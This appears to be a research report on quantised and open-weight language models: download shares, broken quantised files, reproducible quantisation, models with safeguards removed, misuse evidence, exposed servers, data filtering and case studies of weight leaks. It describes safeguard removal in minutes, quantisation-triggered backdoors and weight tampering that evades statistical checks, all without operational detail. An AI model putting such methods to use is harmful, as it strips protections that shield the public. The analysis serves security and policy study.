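Raw download counts can mislead, because some software automatically fetches old models that nobody is really using. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's complete logs for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of the downloads.

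Hired annotators labelled the 200 most downloaded models of each week to identify which were quantised. These 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models made with each method. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, and merging combines the weights of several models.

| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
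|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These figures cover every kind of model, including image generators and programs that classify text. Text generators received 20.3% of downloads in 2025, so the quantised share among them could be well above 12.2%. The count may also miss many quantised copies, because several people often upload their own copy of the same model and none of these may reach the weekly top 200. On the other hand, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights and takes less than 1 GB at 16 bits, so there is little need to shrink it.

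A few groups that repackage other people's models do much of the quantising. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one such group, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) or Qwen (4.6%). Together with two similar groups, it accounted for over 22%, so people often run files from a group that did not help train the model.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 2.67 million models in February 2026 and kept the 66,909 that were at least six months old, larger than 300 MB and liked by two or more users. Names and labels identified 14.7% of the most-liked tenth as quantised, compared with 31.1% of the least-liked 80%, so at least 26% of the whole sample was quantised. When Wu and colleagues sorted the models by recent downloads instead, quantised models were about equally common in both groups. People may download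 a quantised copy but click "like" on the original.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models between November 2023 and March 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for 851,000 models, partly because their data ends earlier and partly because they removed repeat downloads. The newer report leaves GGUF copies out of its count of derived models, so it can't be used to update the 12.2% figure. Download counts also don't measure use directly, since one download might serve one person or a company with thousands of customers.

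### Quantised files that do not work

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested whether published files work at all. It covered 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and another 22 from popular Hugging Face repositories. The Ollama files were all those in 15 model lines that could write code, took up at most 8 GB and stated their precision.

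Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short programming tasks. Working versions of one model family, 23 in all, had each solved every task, so an undamaged file should solve them easily. Patodiya flagged a file as suspect if it solved at most two tasks while high-precision copies of the same model typically solved eight or more. Patodiya then tested the suspect files on all 164 tasks in HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming test.

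Seven of the 305 official files (2.3%) were useless. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All were 2-bit or 3-bit files of models with no more than 4 billion weights. The library had 48 such files, so about one in seven of them failed. None of the failed files crashed or showed an error. The Q2_K copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced strings of unrelated words, but the Q3_K_M copy wrote a fluent introduction and the opening lines of a function, then left out the code itself.

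In the first version of the study, Patodiya blamed faulty conversion. That version had compared the files with another publisher's copies, which used an importance matrix. Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights without one, and every stored weight matched. The files were correct products of llama.cpp's basic method, which simply didn't work for these models. Adding an importance matrix made a large difference to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B:

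| Level | Tasks solved without an importance matrix | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The library's 4-bit file solved 132. The repaired 2-bit files did better than the repaired 3-bit ones, which Patodiya couldn't explain. Model size doesn't explain the failures either, since the 1.5-billion-weight version of the same model, quantised the same way, passed at every level. Llama.cpp requires an importance matrix to create its smallest formats, but not to create Q2_K or the 3-bit levels.

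Patodiya reports that Singh and colleagues had already found three of Ollama's 2-bit files unusable, including one of the seven, but left open whether the files or the models were at fault. In capability experiments, a score of zero on such a file is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do at 2 bits with a better method.

Some failures come from a missing template rather than from the weights. Two community copies of a 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek model lacked the template that marks where a user's message begins and ends, and they solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. When Patodiya supplied the template, they solved 98 and 101.

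The count of seven is a minimum. A file was a suspect only if a high-precision copy of the same model did well, which excluded a small DeepSeek model that did badly even at 16 bits. The test would also miss files that can write code but fail at other tasks. Outside the library, Patodiya found exact copies of the useless Phi-3.5 file in two Hugging Face repositories under unrelated names, and its weights in a third.

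### Which checks catch a broken file

The 15-task test caught all seven and took about 30 seconds per file on a gaming graphics card. To check for failures it had missed, Patodiya gave further tasks to 66 files that had passed, and found none that was useless. The sample was small, so up to 9.9% of files in the part of the library it represents could still be broken.

Perplexity also worked well for detecting broken files. The five broken files that Patodiya measured had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of their 16-bit originals, while 4-bit files were only about 5% above theirs. However, this check needs the original model for comparison, and Patodiya chose the threshold after seeing the results. Checking for answers that repeat themselves or run on until the program cuts them off was less reliable. It caught four of the seven broken files and wrongly flagged six others.

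Comparing a download with the registry's copy would not catch any of the broken files, because the registry itself was distributing them. Five of the files were still online, unchanged, in October 2026. A model that passes all these checks may no longer refuse some harmful requests, because none of the checks includes a harmful request.

### Why a signature on the original does not cover the copy

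A digital signature lets users check who published a file and whether it has changed since. The publisher calculates a "hash", a short number that depends on every byte of the file, and signs it with a secret key. If anyone alters a single byte, the hash no longer matches. Quantisation rewrites almost the whole file, so a developer's signature on the 16-bit weights can't verify a 4-bit copy, even a carefully made one.

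Whoever made the copy can also sign it. But as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the signature proves only who published the copy, not that it came from the developer's weights. Someone who had tampered with the weights could sign the result just as validly.

A user could settle the question by quantising the original again and comparing the two files. Software projects already do something similar. Volunteers compile programs from their source code to check that they get the same bytes as the official version, and over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass this test. To repeat a quantisation exactly, a checker needs:

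- the original weights
- the precision of each matrix, since a level such as Q4_K_M mixes several
- the importance matrix, if there was one
- the version of the quantising program and how its publisher compiled it.

Liu and Tsai looked for this information in the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model files. None recorded all of it. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for up to 148, but only 19 listed the llama.cpp version, and none fully described how it was compiled.

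That last detail matters because versions of the program round differently. To calculate a × b + c, some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end. The answers can differ in the last digit. The quantiser compares several possible scales for each group of weights, and occasionally a difference in that digit changes which scale it picks. In one 1.5-billion-weight model, the two ways of rounding gave different values for 0.22% of the weights.

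Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the 4-bit and 8-bit files of four models whose publisher had provided unusually full information. They couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files from that information alone. Once they added the compiler setting and the precision of each matrix, they reproduced three of the four 4-bit files and all four 8-bit files exactly.

They could not recreate the importance matrix, though. They ran the same sample text through one of the models, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The differences were typically only around 0.005%, yet they changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to supply the importance matrix itself, not just the text they used to make it.

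### What reproducible quantisation would add

If everyone who correctly rebuilds a quantised file gets the same bytes, a single mismatch shows that someone changed the file or that the published information is wrong. One compiler setting made the main types of quantised file identical on the two kinds of computer that Liu and Tsai compared. It raised perplexity negligibly, from 10.744 to 10.750. Llama.cpp did not use this setting by default as of September 2026.

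Without exact matches, a checker has to tolerate small differences, which can conceal tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could slightly change up to about 0.2% of the weights without the changes standing out from ordinary variation. They also found that a carefully targeted change could alter a model's answer and still pass all their statistical tests.

Checking only part of a file doesn't help much against an attacker who changes very little. If *m* of a file's *N* blocks contain changes and the checker examines *k* blocks at random, then

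chance of finding a change ≈ 1 − e^(−km ÷ N)

Checking 1% of the file has about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered block if there are 100, but only a 1% chance if there is one. Most users wouldn't want to rebuild a large file themselves, so Liu and Tsai suggest that independent checkers rebuild it and publish their results in a permanent log.

An exact match would confirm the conversion but not the quality of the result, since five of Patodiya's useless files matched their rebuilds exactly. It also would not show that the original weights were safe. Researchers have shown that weights can be prepared so that a model misbehaves only once quantised, and a faithful rebuild would reproduce the problem.

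### Counting copies without safeguards

The previous section described models that lost refusals by accident, but some people remove refusals on purpose and share the resulting models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count of these. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 known uploaders. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories it found.

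One survey found 3,471 models with their safeguards removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 quantised copies of such models. The search relies on uploaders stating what they have done, so it probably misses copies with neutral names. It also counts repositories, several of which may hold the same weights.

People published about 89 new models with safeguards removed each month until late 2025, when a tool that automates the removal appeared. Over the next four and a half months, they published an average of about 338 a month. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which fit on ordinary laptops, made up 41% of the total.

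These models have an average of 2.4 quantised copies each. One uploader's 192 models account for about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, and the rest average about 1.9. 10a Labs concludes that deleting an original achieves little, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

That seems right for popular models, but the same data suggests that the supply of copies depends on very few people. Three accounts made 52% of them. One of these accounts, with 936 copies (11% of all those in the survey), has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although some of the same models are probably available elsewhere and anyone with an original can quantise it again. Another converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is copies with safeguards removed, so whoever runs it may not be choosing them deliberately.

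*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a journal article by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, examined 8,608 repositories. More than half of the safeguard-removed models used the GGUF format, and 4-bit versions were common, but Sokhansanj found that users downloaded 16-bit and full-precision versions most. This fits poorly with 10a Labs' view that models become widely usable only once someone has quantised them. Many downloaders may have powerful hardware. Others may download the large files to quantise or modify them, which would reconcile the download figures with 10a Labs' view.

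### The Financial Times investigation

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (May 2026) is a syndicated Financial Times report. The Financial Times worked with Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. Its journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without special hardware. In their tests, altered models answered questions about biological weapons, wrote malicious code and produced stories about child sexual abuse. The tests show that these models no longer refuse such requests, but not whether their technical answers are correct or would help anyone carry out an attack.

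The report's best-known figures are that people had used one tool to create more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded these models 13 million times. Both figures come from the tool's author, who may have an interest in showing that it is popular. The survey by 10a Labs allows a rough check on the first figure. Its monthly rates imply about 1,500 new models with their safeguards removed between the tool's release and early March, of which roughly half came from the tool. Reaching 3,500 by late May would have required much faster growth, unless the author also counted quantised copies.

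The 13 million downloads average about 3,700 per model. It is impossible to tell how many people downloaded them, especially if the total includes automatic downloads. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one type with safeguards removed, compared with about 600 in 2024. That count depends on how uploaders label their models, but it also points to rapid growth.

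Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards was a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its models before release. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts the tool, said it bans content that directly supports attacks but allows source code with educational value.

### What is known about misuse

The team at 10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs built on safeguard-removed models and found 1,643. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each.

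These figures reflect what programmers intended and don't measure harm. Few of the programs seem popular. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 programs averaged about seven stars. But criminals have little reason to star a tool in public, and one fraudster could reach many victims with a program no one else uses.

Reports of actual use are mostly anecdotal. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, several people on the social network X said they had used safeguard-removed models to generate pornography. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. These are the users' own claims, and even if true, they don't show whether the answers were accurate or told the users anything new.

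Better evidence is hard to get because developers can't see how people use downloaded models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of safeguard-removed models in cybercrime, says the biggest obstacle to research is finding such models on a large scale. Victims and police who see a fraudulent message or malware may not be able to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it.

It is even harder to know what offenders would have done without unrestricted weights. WXXI News reports that people have also used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence and to create sexual abuse imagery of children. Some users of unrestricted models could have got similar help by jailbreaking a hosted model, although the host might have noticed. None of these surveys measures the harm that occurs now or the harm that would have occurred without unrestricted weights, so they cannot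 show how much harm the weights add.

### Servers open to strangers

People who run models themselves also risk letting anyone on the internet send requests to their model if they set up the software carelessly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 175,000 exposed machines during 293 days of scanning. Of these, 23,000 accounted for most of the activity, which suggests that many of the others were online only briefly.

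Patodiya cites two similar measurements. One found more than 320,000 publicly reachable services, of which 155,423 ran Ollama. The other recorded 152,137 internet addresses with an open Ollama server over a year. Addresses can change, so the second figure may count some machines more than once.

A stranger who finds one of these servers can use the owner's computing power for free, and any abuse may appear to come from the owner. Nearly half of the servers SentinelLABS found were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code or connect to other systems, so a stranger might be able to reach much more than the model. The studies count servers that outsiders could misuse, only some of which will have been hijacked.

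### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model can provide dangerous information. Developers could therefore leave the most hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and used automatic filters to remove text that could help someone develop biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on tests of this subject and just as well on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

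The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

This is a good result, but the attack was fairly cheap. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

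For 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, this gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern data-centre chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would take less than nine hours. Most people would find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of suitable text than to pay for the chip. A government or another well-funded group could probably do both, and the experiment doesn't show how well the models would resist a much larger effort.

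Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt, the filtered models could still use them. A user could supply them through documents or a search tool. This takes more effort than asking the model directly, and the user has to know what to look for, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find.

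The Irish Times reported that OpenAI used filtered data for its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that such models might be too "naive" to recognise when someone was using them for malicious purposes. This limitation matters most in models that still refuse harmful requests, since a copy without safeguards would answer whether or not it recognised the danger.

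Data filtering is also poorly suited to much of the misuse described above. A convincing scam message requires only ordinary writing skills, and much of the knowledge needed to write malware is also needed to write useful software. Developers can't filter the training data of models they have already published, so the thousands of copies without safeguards now online will keep whatever the original models learned.

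## Case reports: model weights that leaked

The best-documented leak of model weights is that of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Within about a week, people were running quantised copies on laptops. Commentators predicted spam, fraud and worse, but three months later critics could point to few harmful uses. When Mistral's Miqu leaked in 2024, the files were already quantised. Users converted them back to 16 bits, which made the model easier to modify but didn't recover the lost precision.

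| Model | Who had the weights | How they became public | Form | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models, October 2022 | The company | An intruder took them | Unquantised | Announced the break-in |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta and approved applicants | Someone posted them on 4chan | 16 bits | Takedown requests |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Mistral and selected customers | A customer's employee posted them | Quantised | Asked for credit |
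| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta, perhaps with partners | Someone posted them a day early | 16 bits | Published the model as planned |

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta published the code for running them but gave the weights only to people in universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories whom it approved case by case. Recipients had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said that few researchers had the computing power to study large models, and that smaller ones would let more people work on problems such as bias and false statements.

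On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent share pieces of it with one another, so the developer has no central copy to remove. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of releasing models. The article called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

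The most detailed account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the files. In an interview transcript posted under his username, shawwn, he says the torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours to download. But one of the first files to arrive contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the models. With that link, he could download from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to fetch all 240 GB in about 18 minutes.

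Presser told other people about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. He assumed thousands of people got the models this way, although he had no count.

The link is also the best public clue to who leaked the weights. Presser thinks the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could have identified them by checking the link against its records. Meta wouldn't answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

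### The takedown requests

Users soon uploaded copies of the weights to Hugging Face, which removed them after Meta complained on 6 March. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also warned users not to upload them. Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script, which downloaded the weights from elsewhere and contained none itself. Meta claimed in the notice that most copies of the script infringed its rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

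These requests made LLaMA harder to find on the best-known sites but didn't affect the torrent or copies people had already downloaded. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, considered this the worst outcome because every malicious actor who looked for the model could get it, while the general public still couldn't get it easily. His description was fair for the first week, when using LLaMA took some technical skill and expensive hardware.

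### llama.cpp and the first quantised copies

On 8 March The Verge wrote that downloading LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research laboratory, said that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version. Meta's own code needed NVIDIA chips.

Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp. He told The Changelog, a programming podcast, that he had been writing a small mathematics library in his spare time. In 2022 he used it to run GPT-2, an older language model, but few people were interested. Within a day or two OpenAI published Whisper, a speech recognition model with a similar structure, and he realised he had already written about 90% of the code it needed. His version became popular because it ran well on ordinary Apple computers.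 He did much the same with LLaMA, keeping the model's design and rewriting the program that performs the calculations.

The project's stated goal was to run LLaMA at 4 bits on a MacBook. Willison (2026) recalls that Gerganov described it as "hacked in an evening" and said he didn't know whether it worked correctly. The first version used plain round-to-nearest quantisation in groups of 32 weights. Anyone with the leaked files could quantise them this way on the computer where they meant to run the model.

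Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, tried it on the first day. He records in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* that the smallest model shrank from 13 GB to 3.9 GB, which is 4.8 bits per weight including the scales (16 × 3.9 ÷ 13). The 13-billion-weight model, which Meta claimed was better than the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on most tests, went from about 24 GB to just under 8 GB. His laptop had far more memory than most, but a file of that size would also fit in 16 GB.

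Others soon ran the smallest model on smaller devices. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, reports that it took about 10 seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, and 26 on a Pixel 6 phone. At those speeds, a 100-token answer takes about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 on the phone, which is too slow for practical use.

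Even on a good laptop, LLaMA was awkward to use. Meta had trained it to continue text, not to follow instructions, and Willison couldn't work out how to make it summarise an article. It correctly described the first Moon landing and wrote working Python code, but when he asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it suggested "The Owl and the Pussycat Café". Presser found that the settings in Meta's code also made the output worse by letting the model repeat itself endlessly, and many early users decided that LLaMA was bad. After changing the settings, he thought it came close to GPT-3.

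LLaMA had hardly any refusals for quantisation to remove. ChatGPT had refused on ethical grounds to write a guide to raising the dead. When Willison gave LLaMA the opening of the guide, it continued with what looked like a library catalogue entry for a book on witchcraft. The loss of refusals described in earlier sections matters for models that learned to refuse before they were published or leaked.

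### Models built on LLaMA

On 6 March Presser predicted that someone would turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT within two years, perhaps one. A week later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers, mostly written by an OpenAI model. They reported that it performed comparably to a GPT-3 model and had cost little to make.

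Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Other groups found a way to share their work without distributing Meta's weights. The makers of Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, published only the difference between the two models:

Vicuna weight = LLaMA weight + published difference

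The published file was useless on its own, but anyone with a copy of LLaMA, whether approved or leaked, could add the two together.

It is hard to tell which of these models depended on the leak, because a university group could have got LLaMA by applying for it. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, used the 13-billion-weight version to make a chatbot called BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega was a 4chan user, but he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

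### Harms predicted and harms reported

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people after the leak to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop called spam and disinformation "eminently possible" and said that fine-tuning might let people get instructions for explosives or malware. Willison added romance scams, hate speech and automated radicalisation to the list. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous capability.

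Three months later two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Their letter is a useful check on the predictions because they wanted to show that the leak was dangerous, so they would have looked for the worst cases to cite. The table compares the predictions with the uses of LLaMA that Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) and the earlier reports mention.

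| Predicted harm | Reported use of LLaMA by early June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | None |
| Romance scams | People generated Tinder profiles and automated conversations |
| Hate speech | BasedGPT, from a copy that its maker called legitimate |
| Disinformation | None deliberate, though Alpaca's public demo gave false answers |
| Automated radicalisation | None |
| Malware or explosives | None |

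Stanford took down the Alpaca demo soon after launching it, partly because of its answers. Writing Tinder messages with a language model may be dishonest, but it isn't fraud, and the more serious abuses in the letter involved other models. People had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer had published the weights, to make pornographic images of real women. They had also used ChatGPT, a hosted service, for malware, phishing and financial fraud.

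The senators did show that LLaMA would help with some of these things. It wrote a message pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But this is evidence of what the model could do, not of how criminals used it.

The lack of reported harm fits what Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers known for their scepticism about AI, wrote at the time of the leak. They said there didn't seem to be any documented cases of malicious use of language models, although people had long predicted a wave of it. They didn't count students cheating or websites full of machine-written filler. Presser suggested that cases were scarce because using a language model for crime takes skill, dedication and time, which he thought criminals usually lack.

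The letter and the press reports cannot rule out harm that nobody noticed or traced to LLaMA, and three months is a short time to investigate. The evidence counts most strongly against the prediction of an immediate and obvious wave of abuse. It is much weaker evidence about small-scale fraud or what later, better models made possible.

### The senators' questions and Llama 2

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta should have expected the weights to spread and had released them with few safeguards and no apparent assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent a leak, and whether it was tracking misuse. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API, or letting them run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled.

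Either option would have kept the weights on Meta's servers but given researchers less freedom to examine or alter the model. The personal links were a weaker safeguard because they couldn't prevent a leak, though they might help Meta identify the leaker afterwards.

Meta did not tighten access to its models after the leak. In March it said that the leak wouldn't end its open research, according to Fortune (2023). VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but told staff that the company remained committed to open science. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The new licence allowed many commercial uses, and anyone who accepted its terms could download the weights.

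It isn't clear whether the leak influenced this decision. The leak may have shown Meta that outside programmers would improve its models for free, but the company already favoured openness. Unlike LLaMA, Llama 2 included chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta also published the versions without this training, so people who didn't want refusals could start from those.

### Miqu: a leak of quantised weights

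On about 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. The model's prompt format matched that of Mistral, a French AI company, and some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in users' tests from the first few days, the model usually did at least as well as Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest published model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. These tests were informal, so they are weak evidence of the model's exact rank.

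Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had posted a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the original model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published, so that a few customers could start work quickly.

Mistral does not seem to have asked for the files to be removed. VentureBeat reported that Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was already out of date and Mistral had shared it, in his words, "quite openly". The watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy, may have helped Mistral identify the customer, but Mensch didn't say so.

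### Converting Miqu back to 16 bits

The leaked files were in GGUF format, at quantisation levels from Q2_K to Q5_K_M. Within days, another user made a 16-bit copy from the largest file. The conversion program dequantises every weight, as llama.cpp does when it runs the model, and writes the results to a 16-bit file. For a model of this size, the new file takes up about 138 GB, nearly three times as much as the Q5_K_M file.

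The extra space contains no new information about the original weights. In the earlier example with a step of 0.1, the weight 0.12 became 0.1, as would any other weight between 0.05 and 0.15, and the file doesn't record the original value. A 16-bit number could represent 0.12 quite accurately, but the person converting the file has only the 0.1.

VentureBeat quotes a machine learning scientist who called the result a "good unquantized version". The copy was unquantised only in format, since it was made from a 5-bit file and should behave almost exactly like that file. That is still good, because models usually lose little quality at 5-bit precision.

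A 16-bit copy is useful for fine-tuning, which changes each weight by tiny amounts. Rounding to a coarse grid would erase most of these changes, as it does those made by unlearning, but at 16 bits they can add up over thousands of training steps. Most programs for fine-tuning and merging models also expected 16-bit files. Users soon fine-tuned the copy to make Senku-70B and later merged it with another model to make Midnight Miqu.

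Fine-tuning can reduce the damage from rounding, because it adjusts the weights to improve predictions, whatever caused the errors. But it fits the weights to the new training text and cannot recover Mistral's original values.

People who wanted a 4-bit version of one of these new models had to round the weights a second time. If the two rounding errors are independent, their variances add:

total error variance = s₁² ÷ 12 + s₂² ÷ 12

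With symmetric rounding, the step is the largest weight divided by 15 at 5 bits and by 7 at 4 bits. The first term is then (7 ÷ 15)², or 22%, of the second. Rounding from 16 bits to 5, converting back to 16 and then rounding to 4 therefore causes about 22% more error variance than rounding the original straight to 4 bits. This extra error is small, so a developer who gives customers only a 5-bit copy does little to limit the value of a leak.

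### NovelAI and Llama 3.1 405B

NovelAI sells a service for writing stories and generating images. In October 2022 it announced that an intruder had broken into its GitHub account and other code storage. The stolen files then spread by torrent. They included source code and image models that NovelAI had adapted from Stable Diffusion. This is the only one of the four cases in which someone is known to have broken into the developer's systems.

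The models had only about a billion weights each and ran on a home graphics card at their original precision, without quantisation. Stable Diffusion's code was public, so users could load the stolen models into programs they already had. Several later anime-style models are widely believed to be built on the stolen ones, though this is hard to prove when people merge many models.

The Llama 3.1 leak is less certain, and it mattered less because Meta published the model a day later. On 22 July 2024 a user posted what appeared to be the 405-billion-weight version on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. The reports came from people who found the files, not from Meta, and nobody has publicly established who posted them. At 16 bits the weights take up 810 GB, which takes 18 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, so many people who started downloading the leaked copy would barely have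 finished before the official one appeared.

### Confirmed cases and allegations

At the end of September 2026, Reuters knew of few cases of stolen model weights. NovelAI and Mistral confirmed their leaks. Meta stopped short of confirming the LLaMA leak in its statement, but the comparison of the files leaves little doubt that it happened. These three cases date from 2022 to 2024.

Some accusations of theft concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than stolen weights. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models to train a competitor.

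Companies may have become better at protecting weights since 2024. Leaking them may also have become less tempting, now that anyone can download strong models legally. Or there may have been thefts that nobody has disclosed.

### What case reports leave out

All four cases became known because someone posted the files publicly. A government or company that steals weights for its own use has strong reason to keep the theft secret. The developer may never notice, or may prefer not to tell its customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each secret theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that ten such thefts all stayed secret would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true figure is unknown, but a short list of known cases is compatible with quite a few secret thefts.

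The list is also a poor guide to who steals weights. Insiders, approved users and hobbyists are prominent in it partly because they wanted other people to have the models, whereas a spy would not have shared them publicly.

The effects of a leak are hard to measure because developers often publish a similar or better model soon afterwards. LLaMA leaked four and a half months before Meta published Llama 2, and Miqu appeared less than three months before Meta published the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. After each release, someone using a leaked model for fraud could have used the published one instead, so removing the leaked copy would have made little difference.

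In March 2023 Willison predicted that, unless Meta relaxed its licence, LLaMA would matter more as proof that such models could run at home than as something people kept using. By December 2024 the laptop on which he had first tried LLaMA could run Llama 3.3, which Meta had published for anyone to download. Willison (2024), in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, put Llama 3.3 in the same class as GPT-4.

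The leak's most lasting effect may have been on software. Willison credits llama.cpp with starting the movement to run language models on personal computers. Many of the first users who tested and improved the program probably had leaked weights, because few people had approved ones. But Gerganov had written most of the underlying library before LLaMA existed, and with Llama 2 coming in July, a similar program would probably have appeared within months even without the leak.

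## Expert assessments and developers' defences against weight theft

Known leaks reveal little about secret theft, so the public must rely on experts' judgement and on what developers report about their own security. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, concluded that no company could yet protect model weights from the most determined state attackers. Developers have since restricted access to their weights and the flow of data out of their systems, but there is little public evidence from outside tests of these controls. Quantisation makes weights harder to protect because a smaller copy takes less time to send out.

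### How RAND made its assessment

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (its conclusion gives 31). Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. The other 18, more than half, worked or had worked at leading AI companies, so they knew the systems well but had ties to the kind of company under assessment.

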